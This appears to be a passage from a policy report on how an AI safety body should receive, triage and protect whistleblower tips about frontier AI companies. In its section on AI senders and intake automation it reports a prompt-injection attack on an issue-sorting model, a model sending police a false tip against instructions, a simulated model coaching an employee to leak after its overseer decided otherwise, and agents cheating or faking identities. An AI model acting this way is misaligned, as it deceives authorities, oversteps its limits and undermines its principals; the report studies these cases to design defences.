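The source also needs to hear from a person quickly. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, Ganz and Koch (2026) recommend fixed deadlines for a first reply because potential whistleblowers otherwise tend to believe that nobody will act. Ganz and Koch call this belief the main deterrent. Beri and Baker found it in at least 40% of their cases. Everyone they studied reported anyway, so the belief may be more common among people who stayed silent. The AI Office's limit of seven working days would use up most of Company A's ten.

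### The first questions

The first reply should be short. Beri and Baker cite a study of 26 whistleblowers in the drug industry, half of whom had stress-related health problems such as insomnia and panic attacks. A frightened person may not finish a long questionnaire. Five questions would be enough to begin:

1. What did you see yourself, when, and on which version of the model?
2. What did a colleague or an AI system tell you?
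3. What do you conclude from this, and could there be an innocent explanation?
4. What will happen if nobody acts, and on what date?
5. Whom have you told, if you are willing to answer?

Company A's engineer might reply that they saw a score on an internal results page, that a colleague said managers had discussed it, and that the company must have hidden it. A specialist can look for the score. The claim that the company hid it is a conclusion about other people's motives. Even if the engineer is honest and right about the score, that conclusion would be wrong if the company had run a better test a week later.

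The dates matter because tips are often old when they arrive. At least two-thirds of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers first reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. That is quick for a fraud, but an AI company could replace the model in that time. Half of the whistleblowers went first to someone inside their organisation. The body needs to know whether Company A's engineer did the same, because the company may then already suspect who sent the tip.

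The page with the form should also list what sources must not send, because a warning in the first reply comes too late for someone who has already attached the files. Sources should not copy model weights. A thief who took the weights from the body's computers could run the model without safeguards, and the body doesn't need them to check whether a test result exists. Sources should also leave out laboratory instructions, genetic sequences and the model's answers to dangerous biological questions. The name of the test, the date, the model version and the score are enough for triage. If hazardous material arrives anyway, the duty officer should lock the file and call a specialist with permission to read it.

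Officers also should not ask a source to find more documents. The source may have no right to open them, and American law gives only limited protection to people who hand over trade secrets. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that since 2016 people have had immunity for disclosing trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. Someone who reports a danger but suspects no breach is not covered, so the form should include an optional question about whether the source suspects one. Company A's engineer could answer that the safety report may be misleading, and the immunity might then apply.

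Some people will want advice before they send anything. Beri and Baker suggest that an AI whistleblower office include an advice service for people who are distressed or unsure whether they have grounds to report. Until that service exists, the body could direct people to lawyers and to Third Opinion, a service run by the AI Whistleblower Initiative where insiders can anonymously ask independent experts a question without revealing confidential information.

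### Dangers that break no rule

The question about a breach has to stay optional. If the body required insiders to allege an offence, it would turn away warnings about new dangers, which legislators have not had time to address. It would also be asking engineers to make a legal judgment before anyone had read the tip.

Accepting a tip is a separate decision from protecting the person who sent it. Bommasani and colleagues explain that existing laws tend to protect whistleblowers who report on an appropriate topic and follow the established procedure. An AI safety body can't widen those laws, but it can read any tip it receives. Its tip form should state that the law may not protect every report the body accepts, so that people don't assume submitting a tip gives them legal protection.

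Ganz and Koch argue that the law should cover serious dangers however they arise, but SB 53 lists particular kinds of catastrophe. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a model that can guide someone through a terrorist attack with conventional explosives, which the list in a draft of the Act did not cover. The final list would probably leave it out too, because its only weapons category is limited to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and its other categories concern acts by the model itself. An intake officer who sorted tips by that list would reject a warning about explosives, even if hundreds of people were at risk.

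*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a government-led project to build very advanced AI, suggests protecting people who reasonably believe that their disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. This test is wider than current law, which requires a "substantial and specific danger". As a legal standard, it might protect almost any worried employee. It works better as a rule for accepting tips, where the only consequence is that an official reads the message.

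The body still needs some limit on what it accepts, or general fears about AI will fill its queue. It could require at least one detail that someone can check, such as a named model, an event, a document or a date. Messages without one could go to the staff who advise ministers on policy.

### Rivals, hoaxers and foreign services

Anyone can use a public form, including a competitor who would profit if Company A released its model late. But a bad motive doesn't make a claim false. Beri and Baker found apparent grudges in at least a third of their cases, and at least a fifth of their whistleblowers had both a grudge and a moral motive. The body should judge a rival's tip by its evidence, as it would any other, but it should be slower to restrict the company, because a rival can gain from a delay even if the claim turns out to be false. Before it asks for a postponement, it should have some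 evidence that didn't come from the sender.

Hoaxes waste time, but Beri and Baker argue that the number of false tips matters less than how often they succeed. If regulators punish companies based on false tips, a company has less reason to obey the rules, since it may be punished either way. Their argument rests on economic theory, and they offer no measurements from AI companies, but it still supports a low bar for reading a tip and a much higher one for acting on it.

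A foreign intelligence service might use the inbox to slow down a leading company, plant malicious software or find out what the body knows. Officers should open attachments on a computer with no network connection and never mention one tip while asking about another. An officer who asked, "Is this the test we heard about in June?" would reveal to a spy that the body had another source at Company A. A foreign service may also send a genuine stolen document, so security staff should look into the sender while specialists assess the claim.

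The number of tips will be harder to manage than malicious tips. Two people sent the SEC about 12,000 tips in one year, and someone with AI agents could send as many in an afternoon. The body will probably need its own AI to translate messages and group similar ones, but a sender can attack that AI. Krebs on Security (2026) describes an attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant whose developers used a Claude model to sort incoming problem reports. On 28 January an attacker submitted a report whose title looked like a note about performance but contained an instruction to install a software package. The attack left thousands of computers with a rogue AI agent that had full access to the system.

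A tip could carry hidden instructions in the same way, perhaps for the sorting model to mark the tip as spam or forward other messages. The model should therefore have no access to sources' details and no power to close a tip, send a message or install anything. A person should also read a random sample of the tips it ranks lowest.

### Tips from AI agents

Some of these messages will come from AI agents that nobody told to send them. On 18 July 2026, during an automated test, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. KSL's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police website*, a Reuters story, describes it as the first known case of its kind. According to The News International's *Anthropic’s AI goes rogue, sends police a fake homicide tip* (2026), Anthropic had instructed the model not to create accounts or submit false details.

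The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near a street named on the police's page, so anyone who had read the page could have written the tip. Officers can test a tip from any sender in the same way, by setting aside every detail that was already public and looking at what remains.

The police treated the message as spam and never sent it to investigators. They learned what it was only on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026), when Anthropic told them. Discarding the message did not harm the murder inquiry, but an AI safety body that did the same would lose evidence that a model under test had disobeyed its instructions and reached a government website. Suspected AI messages should go into a separate queue that someone checks every day.

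The evidence that models report their users or employers comes mostly from tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 gave an early warning about this behavior. In a passage quoted by the technology news site BGR, it said that whistleblowing by a model might be appropriate in theory but could go wrong if users gave the model "incomplete or misleading information". It advised caution with instructions that encourage a model to act boldly in such situations.

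The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) describes a later simulation that resembles the Company A case. Researchers placed Claude Opus 4.5 in a fictional Anthropic safety team and led it to conflicting results in the safety evaluation of a forthcoming model. Claude e-mailed a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive, who replied that he had seen the evidence and would go ahead. Claude said it respected his decision. It then tried to alert outside researchers, and when that failed, it gave the evidence to a junior employee and coached her on how to leak it.

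The simulation is poor evidence of how often this would happen in a real company. The model's instructions included doing "the right thing, even when it's hard", and Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, told the Bureau that researchers can design such scenarios to produce a particular outcome. But Aengus Lynch, the lead researcher, said that much of what moved the employee to leak came from the AI, and the simulation does show how a real employee's tip could consist largely of a model's reading of the files. Company A's engineer may never have opened the results page, and may be repeating an assistant's mistaken summary of it. The second of the five questions mentions AI systems for this reason.

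Agents have also complained about one another. *Агенти ШІ тепер можуть робити доноси один на одного* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked on mathematical problems. One found a loophole, and cheating spread. About a quarter of the agents checked the cheats' false proofs and complained to the organisers. When they got no support, some used a tool meant for reporting software faults. Agents with something to report may likewise use whichever government form accepts text, so the body should forward such messages from its press, careers and technical-support pages to the duty officer.

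Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) reports that two hotlines for AI agents opened in September. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, built one for agents that can read web pages but not send anything, so an agent writes its message into the address of the page it requests. The other hotline also accepts reports from people. Neither belongs to a government, but an AI safety body could arrange to receive their serious reports.

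The body's tip form should let an AI sender identify itself without penalty. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security expert Bruce Schneier published an e-mail from a self-described agent. The sender complained that websites block bots whether or not they admit to being bots, which encourages them to hide it. A reader wondered whether a person was behind the e-mail, and Schneier conceded that this was possible. An officer should ask a declared agent what task it had, which records support its claim, and whether a person can confirm any of it. An insider who uses an agent to write is still a source and needs the same protection as any other.

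Several matching tips may come from one sender. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the UK AI Security Institute disclosed a case in which an AI agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The agent invented several online identities to pressure the person who had to approve the code, but that person refused. Officers should count matching tips as one until each contains something its sender could not have copied from the others.

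Outside of tests, none of these agents accurately warned a government about the agent's own developer. The safety body should therefore start by treating a tip from an AI as probably false but possibly true.

### Three estimates and one rule

Triage requires an estimate of the probability that the claim is true, the harm if it is, and the time before that harm becomes irreversible. Only part of the harm counts in deciding whether to check, because some of it may happen whatever officials do. The part they could still prevent is the avoidable harm. A check is worth making when:

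**probability × avoidable harm > cost of the check**

The cost includes staff time, computing, the delay to other tips, and any risk that the check will expose the source.

Suppose 10% of tips like the one about Company A are true. The body should replace this assumed starting figure, called a prior, with one based on its own record once it has closed enough cases. The engineer has sent two screenshots and answered the first questions. Suppose specialists judge this evidence to be six times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. For example, 60% of true tips might come with evidence this good, but only 10% of false ones.

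Out of 100 such tips, 10 would be true and 90 false. Six of the true tips and 9 of the false ones would have evidence this good, so 6 of the 15 tips with such evidence, or 40%, would be true. The same calculation is quicker with odds. The prior odds are 1 to 9, and evidence this good is six times as likely if a tip is true, so the odds become 6 to 9, a probability of 40%.

The factor of six has to come from details that an outsider would struggle to invent, such as the company's internal name for the test, because anyone can fake a screenshot in minutes. If specialists think a clever forger could have known those details, the evidence might be only twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and the probability falls to 18%. They must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. A second message with the same screenshots would add no new information, but multiplying by six again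 would raise the probability to 80%.

The next step is to estimate the harm. Suppose that, if the claim is true, releasing the model as planned creates a one-in-1,000 chance of an attack that does $1 billion of damage. The expected harm is then $1 million. If action before the release could prevent half of it, the avoidable harm is $500,000. Multiplying that by a 40% probability that the claim is true gives $200,000, so a check that costs $30,000 is clearly worth making. At 18% the figure is still about $90,000, and the check would pay for itself at any probability above 6%. Including deaths would strengthen the case for checking.

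Suppose the queue also contains a tip that another company deletes its monitoring logs too early. The tip is 70% likely to be true and the avoidable harm is $600,000, so its expected value is $420,000, more than twice that of the Company A tip. The same specialists would need four days for either check. If they started with the logs on day three, they would not finish with Company A until day 11, after the release. If they started with Company A, they would reach the logs four days late, which might lose $5,000 a day, or $20,000 in total. They should check the Company A tip first because delaying it would lose far more.

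The harm from missing the deadline depends on the kind of release. If Company A published the model's weights, nobody could recall the copies. If customers used the model on the company's servers, Company A could still add filters or withdraw the model, but it could not take back advice the model had already given. Staff are already using the model, so the danger from internal deployment is present during the ten days before release.

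Most of the numbers in this method are guesses, and multiplying them can make a hunch look like a measurement, particularly if a figure of 40% later appears in a briefing to a minister without the assumptions behind it. But officials who avoid numbers still have to rank tips, and their colleagues will find it harder to see where they disagree. Officials can reduce this risk by writing down ranges and asking whether the decision changes within them. One specialist might put the Company A claim at 10% and another at 60%. Both are above 6%, so they can stop arguing and start the check. If one had said 3%, they would know they needed another answer from the engineer.

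The rule is less reliable for extreme claims. A hoaxer who writes that a model will kill everyone is claiming a harm so large that even a tiny probability seems to justify any expense. Officials should estimate the harm from the facts in the tip, not the sender's description of it, and begin with the easiest check that could prove the claim wrong. These precautions can fail, so people have to make the final decision.

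### The review panel

Three people would be enough for an urgent tip: a senior official who can assign staff, a specialist in the kind of test concerned, and the intake officer, who knows which details might identify the source. A lawyer should be available by telephone. Ganz and Koch want any agency that receives AI tips to have its own technical expertise or ready access to it. This panel needs that expertise because generalists could not judge whether the engineer's evidence deserves a factor of six or two. Nobody who negotiates with Company A for access to its models should sit on the panel.

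The panel would work like the NRC's review board but would have to meet within 48 hours instead of 30 days. Each member should write down their estimates before the discussion, so that they don't just adopt the senior official's opinion. The panel can then decide to check the claim, ask the source for more information, pass the tip to another authority, wait until a set date, or close the case.

They should put the decision in writing, with the estimates, the reasons and any disagreement. The record should also name the person responsible for the next step and set a deadline for it, which FDA officials did not have when they postponed the Abbott inspection.

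For Company A, the panel might record a probability of 10 to 60%, assign the check to a biological-weapons specialist starting on day three, and meet again on day seven, when the specialist reports. It should also forbid anyone to contact the company about the test until the intake officer has worked out how to ask without casting suspicion on the eight people who saw the result.

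## Protecting the source

The engineer at Company A wrote anonymously, and the review panel has told its staff not to approach the company yet. The engineer still risks re-identification, which is when someone works out who an unnamed source is from the tip or from the body's response to it.

An anonymous source withholds their name from the body, while a confidential source gives it on the promise that the body won't disclose it. Officials can't leak an anonymous source's name or be forced by a court to hand it over, because they don't have it. But they also can't phone the source to warn them that the company has started looking for them, or confirm to an employment tribunal that the person before it sent the tip. Beri and Baker add that some whistleblowers may prefer to be known, because retaliation against a named person is easier to see and companies may avoid it for that reason.

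A source can give up anonymity later but can't get it back, so the body should let people start without giving a name and should not press them for one. The random code from the inbox would let Company A's engineer prove months later that the tip was theirs. The SEC instead relies on an anonymous source's lawyer, whose name it knows. The source must reveal their own identity before the SEC pays an award.

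### Legal duties and their exceptions

Once a safety body knows a source's name, the source depends on the law and the body's staff to keep it confidential. The SEC's Rule 21F-7, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires the agency to withhold information likely to reveal a whistleblower's identity. The rule covers people who used the SEC's official procedure, so someone who confides in an acquaintance at the agency may not be protected. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission has a similar duty under *§ 165.4 Confidentiality*, published in the eCFR.

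The SEC's rule has three exceptions. The agency may reveal the information to a defendant in a court or administrative case when it is required to. It may share the information with prosecutors and other regulators, including foreign ones, if it decides this is necessary to protect investors and serve the purposes of securities law. It may also disclose the information as the federal Privacy Act allows. American authorities that receive the information take on the same duty of confidentiality, but foreign authorities do not, and the SEC decides what assurances to ask of them.

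The European Union's Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), gives the source more say. Article 16 forbids authorities to reveal a source's identity to anyone except the staff authorised to handle reports, unless the source explicitly consents. An authority may make an exception only if the law requires disclosure in an official investigation or court case and the disclosure is necessary and proportionate. It must normally tell the source beforehand and explain its reasons in writing, unless doing so would jeopardise the investigation or court case.

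Article 16 also covers any other information from which someone could deduce the source's identity, directly or indirectly. At Company A, the score itself could help identify the engineer, so an authority bound by Article 16 would arguably need the engineer's consent before quoting the score to the company, even if it never mentioned a name.

Both rules make an exception for court cases because defendants have a right to answer the evidence against them. If a regulator fined Company A over its safety report, the company could ask where the accusation came from. The regulator can best protect the source by building a case that does not need the tip. If it obtains the test result from the company's own records, it can use those records in court, though a judge might still want to know what led the regulator to look at them.

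Officials should not promise absolute secrecy. They can promise not to volunteer the source's name to the company, but before the source decides whether to give a name, they should explain when a court could force them to disclose it. The British and American AI institutes have no publicly known confidentiality rule for insiders' tips, so their officials could offer little more than a personal assurance.

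### Trade secrets

Company A's test results are probably trade secrets, which the Institute for Law & AI defines as information that is valuable because it is secret and that a company takes reasonable steps to protect. Stealing a trade secret to benefit someone else economically is a federal crime in the United States, with a maximum sentence of ten years. Prosecutors are unlikely to charge an engineer who warns officials about a biological danger, but the company might sue.

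If the engineer suspects the law was broken, the 2016 immunity for confidential reports to officials or lawyers may help. The statute, printed in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, covers contractors and consultants as well as employees. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements. An employer that fails to do so can't recover extra damages or legal fees if it later sues the employee over a trade secret.

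The immunity has other gaps besides not covering dangers that break no law. It protects people only against claims under trade-secret law, so a company could still sue for breach of a confidentiality agreement, though the Institute for Law & AI notes that courts sometimes refuse to enforce such agreements against whistleblowers. The immunity also doesn't excuse unlawful access, such as opening a colleague's files without permission. The official who receives the tip must be federal, state or local. On a plain reading, this means an engineer in San Francisco who writes to the EU's AI Office or the UK AI Security Institute has no immunity.

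Sources also can't be sure the immunity will end a lawsuit quickly. Miller Nash's *A new court decision reveals pitfalls that may prevent whistleblower immunity* describes how an employee named Loftus took company documents and gave at least some of them to his lawyer. He asked the court to dismiss his employer's claim because of the immunity. The court refused, partly because it could not tell how significant the documents were or whether the lawyer had received all of them. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2017) argues that Congress meant to spare sources the lawsuit itself, not just give them a defence.

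A court first granted the immunity in March 2018, almost two years after the law took effect, according to Winston & Strawn's *Immunity granted for first time under Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2018). The case concerned a dismissed manager who had given documents to her lawyer under a court order in a discrimination lawsuit. Her disclosure was very different from a confidential warning about an AI model, so the case is weak evidence of how Company A's engineer would fare.

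An AI safety body could at least help sources avoid Loftus's problem by giving each one a dated receipt. The receipt would list the files the body received and record that the source sent them in confidence to report a suspected breach, if that was the purpose. It should stay in the inbox, where the source can open it with their code. If Company A found a copy on the engineer's laptop, it would have strong evidence that the engineer was the source.

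### Why AI teams are easy to search

An AI company that wants to find a source can often begin with a short list of suspects, because few people know the details of a sensitive test and the company's computers record who opens the results. Companies have good reasons to keep these records, which also help catch spies and thieves, but the records would show Company A which of the eight people opened the results page and when.

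The American intelligence contractor Reality Winner was caught in this way. In 2017 she mailed a classified report to The Intercept, a news website. According to an FBI affidavit, the website gave a copy to the government while checking whether it was real. Creases in the pages suggested that someone had printed the report and carried it out of a secure building. An internal audit found that six people had printed it, and that only Winner's work computer showed email contact with the website. A court later sentenced her to more than five years in prison.

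The Intercept was trying to confirm a document, and an AI safety body would be doing the same if it showed Company A one of the engineer's screenshots. A screenshot can contain a user name, a time or a hidden mark. The wording of a tip could also identify the source, because the company could use a language model to compare it with the eight employees' internal messages. Officials should never show the company the original files or quote the source's sentences.

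Beri and Baker describe the AI industry as relatively tight-knit and cite a former OpenAI researcher's remarks about the San Francisco "rumour mill". A source might share a flat with a colleague or meet the body's own specialist at a party. The same contacts that help the body recruit good technical staff can pass a careless remark back to the company.

### The OpenAI dismissals

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety staff, which became public on 1 October 2026, suggests how a company might search for a source. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and the third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a research organisation that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident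 independently.

OpenAI says the three researchers it fired mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not publish the specific reasons. After the researchers released a letter on 8 October, OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

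The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He said that "talking to METR was my job". Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's e-mail. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by people who support whistleblowers, adds that she said she had opened the e-mail by accident and reported it within minutes. It also reports that Balesni was told he talked too much to outside safety organisations. The three wrote in their letter that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

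*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three researchers after checking their personal phones. The company had reportedly found that they had turned on disappearing messages in their encrypted Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

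These accounts don't establish who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing more sensitive information, and the researchers have an interest in defending themselves. Neither side has described a tip to a government, so the dispute doesn't show that OpenAI would punish one. But it does suggest that a company may look well beyond its own servers for evidence. Disappearing messages are an ordinary precaution for someone with a secret, but here they reportedly became part of the case against the people who used them.

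An AI safety body should therefore not ask sources to message an official from their everyday phone, even through an encrypted app. The body should advise them on its inbox page to use a device and network unconnected to their employer, and to avoid opening extra files at work after they decide to report. The dismissals may also make other insiders more cautious. The researchers said in their letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the case had made its staff afraid to speak.

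Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI on 29 October, asking it to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. Constantin reports that their letter also refers to two employees who, months before the Hugging Face breach, warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Such employees would be among the first suspects if anyone later sent a tip about the same problem, as the three objectors would be at Company A.

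### The odds for eight suspects

Suppose Company A learns that one of the eight people with access to the full result has talked. If it has no reason to suspect anyone in particular, each has a one-in-eight chance of being the source.

The company does have a reason, because three of the eight objected internally. Suppose it thinks an objector is four times as likely to report as one of the others. Give each objector a weight of 4 and each of the other five a weight of 1. The weights add up to 17:

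**3 × 4 + 5 × 1 = 17**

Each objector then has a 4 in 17 chance of being the source, or about 24%, and each of the others has a chance of about 6%. The three objectors together account for 71%. The factor of four is an assumption, but a larger factor would raise their combined share. If the company thought objectors ten times as likely as the others to report, that share would be 86%.

If Company A dismissed one objector on these odds, it would punish the wrong person about three times in four. The engineer's two fellow objectors never agreed to take this risk and may not know about the tip. The body should therefore limit the suspicion it creates even if the engineer is willing to be exposed.

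An information request, a formal demand for documents or answers, can narrow the list. Suppose officials ask Company A for one biological test by its internal name and quote the score from the engineer's screenshot. The company checks its records and finds that only four of the eight had opened the page with that score, and that two of those four are objectors. The weights now add up to 10, so each objector has a 40% chance of being the source. If the request also mentioned the date of the screenshot, and only one person had opened the page that day, the company would have identified the source.

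A broader request makes it much harder for the company to identify the source. Officials could ask each of five companies for a list of every biological-weapons test it had run in the past six months. If Company A knew that a tip about one of the five had prompted the request, but had no reason to suspect that the tip was about itself rather than another company, it would put the chance that one of its own staff had talked at 20%. The chance that any particular objector was the source would then fall from 24% to about 5%.

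Company A has a reason, however, because it knows that it left out a result. It might think there is a 50% chance that the tip concerned its own test. Each objector's chance of being the source would then be about 12%, which is half what it would be if the company were certain that someone had talked, but still uncomfortably high.

The safest request is one that the company would have received anyway. If the body asks every developer for a complete list of its dangerous-capability tests two weeks before each release, Company A can infer almost nothing from the request about whether anyone has talked. The body has to start this routine before the first tip arrives, because few people would believe a request was routine if they had never seen one like it before. Even an institute without legal powers could ask for the lists as part of its voluntary testing arrangements.

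The drawback is that Company A might leave the result out of the list too. The body would then know that the company's answer conflicted with the tip, but it couldn't say so without revealing that it had a source. It would have to look for other evidence or ask whether the engineer was willing to take a larger risk.

This calculation helps the intake officer compare two draft requests before sending either. The officer may find that a harmless-looking detail would cut the list from eight people to two. Nobody at Company A is likely to do the same arithmetic, but a manager might simply remember who complained most loudly.

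### Duties inside the body

The body should keep two files for each tip. The identity file would hold the source's name, if known, the original messages and screenshots, and anything about the source's job. Only the intake officer and a deputy should be able to open it. The claim file would hold a neutral summary for everyone else, such as "This autumn, Company A tested whether its new model would help with biological weapons and omitted a poor result". A specialist who needs the exact score or date should ask the intake officer, who can judge what the detail would reveal about the source.

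This separation takes time, and a specialist who sees only a summary may miss a clue in the screenshots. For a technical tip, the intake officer may have to show one specialist the originals. The body should then record the specialist's name and the reason for the access.

The body should automatically log each time someone opens either file. An official from outside the team should check the log every week and ask about any access without an obvious purpose. The log needs protection too, because an entry showing that a biological-weapons specialist had opened a Company A file would reveal a good deal about the tip. A calendar invitation with the company's name in the title would do the same.

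The EU Directive also requires authorities to delete personal data that are clearly irrelevant to a report, and to keep reports no longer than is necessary and proportionate. Both rules reduce what a later break-in could expose. If Company A's engineer mentions a colleague's illness, for example, the intake officer should delete that detail.

Staff should not handle a tip about a company they have ties to. Before any tip arrives, the body should ask staff to declare any shares they own in frontier AI companies, and any past jobs, job applications, close friends or relatives at them. Asking only after a tip comes in would reveal which company it concerned. A former OpenAI employee who still owns shares in it should not read a tip about the company, however honest they are, because a source who later found out would have good reason to distrust the body. A small institute may have only one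 expert in a subject, so it should arrange to borrow another from elsewhere in government if that person has a conflict.

Before officials take any step that could expose a source, they should describe that specific step and get the source's consent. The intake officer might write: "We want to ask Company A for all its biological tests since June. It may guess that someone talked. Do you agree?" A general tick-box on the form would not be enough, because nobody can judge the risk of a step that officials have not yet planned.

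With ten days until the release, the engineer might have 24 hours to reply. If no answer came, the body should choose a step that would not expose the engineer. It could make an exception if waiting would probably lead to deaths, but only with written approval from its head and after ruling out less revealing options. Staff should warn the engineer through the inbox before acting. This exception is narrower than the NRC's exception for emergencies.

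### How often sources suffer retaliation

Beri and Baker's study has the best available numbers for designing an AI whistleblower office, although none of its cases concerns a frontier AI company. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. For each case they filled in 58 fields using interviews, news reports and academic work, which usually took 90 to 180 minutes. Where they could not establish a fact, they gave a range.

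Between 57% and 67% of these whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Harassment was the most common form, at 27% to 37%, followed by unjust dismissal, at 20% to 30%. Four people, three of whom worked for private companies, received death threats. Reporting harmed the careers of 43% to 57% but helped the careers of 17% to 30%. At least 43% feared retaliation.

Only four of the 30 (13%) sought anonymity. All four obtained it at first, but two, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, later lost it. Both had leaked government secrets to publishers, not to a regulator, so this failure rate of two in four can't be used to estimate how often engineers would be exposed after reporting to an official body.

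The sampling method probably distorts the other figures. People on a list of notable whistleblowers are more likely to have given their names, since a named person makes a better news story. They may also have suffered more than average, because a dramatic dismissal attracts attention. The sample contains only successful whistleblowers, as Beri and Baker acknowledge. Almost three-quarters of the cases were American, and 43% concerned government bodies.

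The sample is also small. Even if the 30 people were a random sample of all whistleblowers, a retaliation rate of around 60% would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. The study is good evidence that retaliation is a common risk for whistleblowers who become well known, but an engineer at Company A can't use it to estimate how likely they are to lose their job.

Besides anonymous reporting, Beri and Baker recommend strong computer security, a retaliation ban that officials enforce proactively, and witness protection for people who face threats of violence. They favor anonymity because a company can't easily retaliate against someone it can't identify, and because an anonymous inbox costs little. Neither reason depends on the 13% figure.

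### What a body can do about retaliation

Most AI safety bodies can't order a company to give someone their job back. But a regulator without that power can still punish an attempt to find a source, as two British regulators did at Barclays.

In June 2016 Barclays received an anonymous letter with allegations about a recently hired senior employee and about how the bank's chief executive, Jes Staley, had handled earlier concerns about that person. Staley asked the bank's security team to find out who had written it. Colleagues told him that this was inappropriate. He asked again in July, believing he now had clearance, and the security team got help from an American law-enforcement agency but never identified the author.

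The bank's board learned of the search in early 2017, after an employee raised a concern about it. In May 2018 the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Staley a total of £642,430. They found that he had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence, because he had a conflict of interest and should have kept his distance. They did not find that he had acted without integrity, and he stayed in his job until 2021. Barclays also cut his bonus by £500,000, and New York's financial regulator fined the bank $15 million.

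The search itself was the misconduct, so the regulators did not have to show that anyone had lost a job. They could act because British rules hold senior bankers personally responsible for their conduct. An AI safety body would need a similar law before it could fine an executive who ordered a search of eight employees' phones. Ganz and Koch would go further and make managers who retaliate criminally liable, because a large AI company can treat compensation payments as a cost of doing business.

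Without such a law, a body can help most by providing evidence. An employee who claims retaliation usually has to connect the dismissal with the report. With the source's consent, the body can give a court or tribunal a signed statement that it received the tip on a certain date. Ganz and Koch recommend a rule, modelled on a Californian law, that would presume a dismissal within 90 days of a protected report was retaliation. The date would matter even more under that rule. The engineer should also save their own record of past appraisals, if they can do so lawfully, because the company may claim it dismissed them for poor work.

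The body can refer a retaliation case to labour authorities or help the source find a lawyer. AIWI keeps a list of lawyers, some of whom work for free, and offers grants for legal defence. American prosecutors can act in some cases, because it is a federal crime to retaliate against someone for giving a law-enforcement officer truthful information about a possible federal offence. An institute that only tests models would probably not count as law enforcement, and this protection would not cover a tip about a danger that breaks no law.

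Officials should be careful about writing to the company on a source's behalf. A letter objecting to one engineer's dismissal could confirm the company's suspicion that the engineer was the source. Unless the source agrees to that risk, the body should write about the whole team, as the NRC does when it sends a letter about a workplace where employees are afraid to raise safety concerns. It could also send every developer the same notice in advance that it will report suspected retaliation to the authorities that can punish it. Ganz and Koch want the law to protect anyone a company believes is a whistleblower, which would help employees who had raised objections but told nobody outside the company.

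An AI engineer may worry more about money and immigration status than about the dismissal itself. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic's engineers, 44 to 57% of it in shares or similar rights. They want compensation to cover lost equity explicitly. Many engineers in the United States also depend on their employer for a visa, and might have to leave before a court heard their case. Ganz and Koch propose temporary permission to stay, while Beri and Baker suggest a special American visa for people who help law enforcement. A safety body can't grant either, but it can ask the immigration authorities in advance what evidence they would need, so that a source who loses a job doesn't have to wait while the two offices work it out.

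## Checking the technical claim

Specialists start on the Company A tip on day three and report to the review panel on day seven. How much they can establish by then depends mostly on where the evidence is. Anyone can read a published safety report or query a released model. But the company keeps its test logs on its own computers, so officials need its consent or a legal power to read them. Some claims also concern a specific version of a model that may never be available outside the company.

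### The evidence for five kinds of claim

Most technical tips will probably concern one of five problems. The table lists what officials could learn about each from public access, the company's records and the exact version of the model.

| Claim | Public access | Company's records | Exact model version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company hid or altered a test result | Whether the safety report mentions the test | Logs, the model's raw answers, marking instructions, drafts of the report | Whether the result recurs |
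| Staff use a model unsafely inside the company | The company's published rules, and little else | Who may use the model, what it may change, which alerts staff dismissed | Whether the model can get round its controls |
| Someone stole the model's weights, or easily could | Copies offered online | Download logs, network traffic, security audits | Whether a suspected copy matches |
| The company did not report an incident | Victims' logs, police reports, service failures | Alerts, repair records, transcripts of what the model did | Whether it happens again in the same conditions |
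| The model acts against its developers' intent | Users' experience of a released version | Transcripts, training records, earlier complaints from staff | How often the behaviour occurs |

When a company hides a worrying result, officials need different evidence for the danger than for the concealment. They can test for the danger themselves if they have the model, but only the company's records or another insider can show that managers knew about it.

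A company can also alter a result without changing any of the model's answers. Testers often use a second AI model to mark the answers, and changing the marking instructions can lower the score. In 2025, AISI published a statistical framework for assessing these automatic markers. Officials who suspect an altered result should ask for the raw answers and the marking instructions as well as the score.

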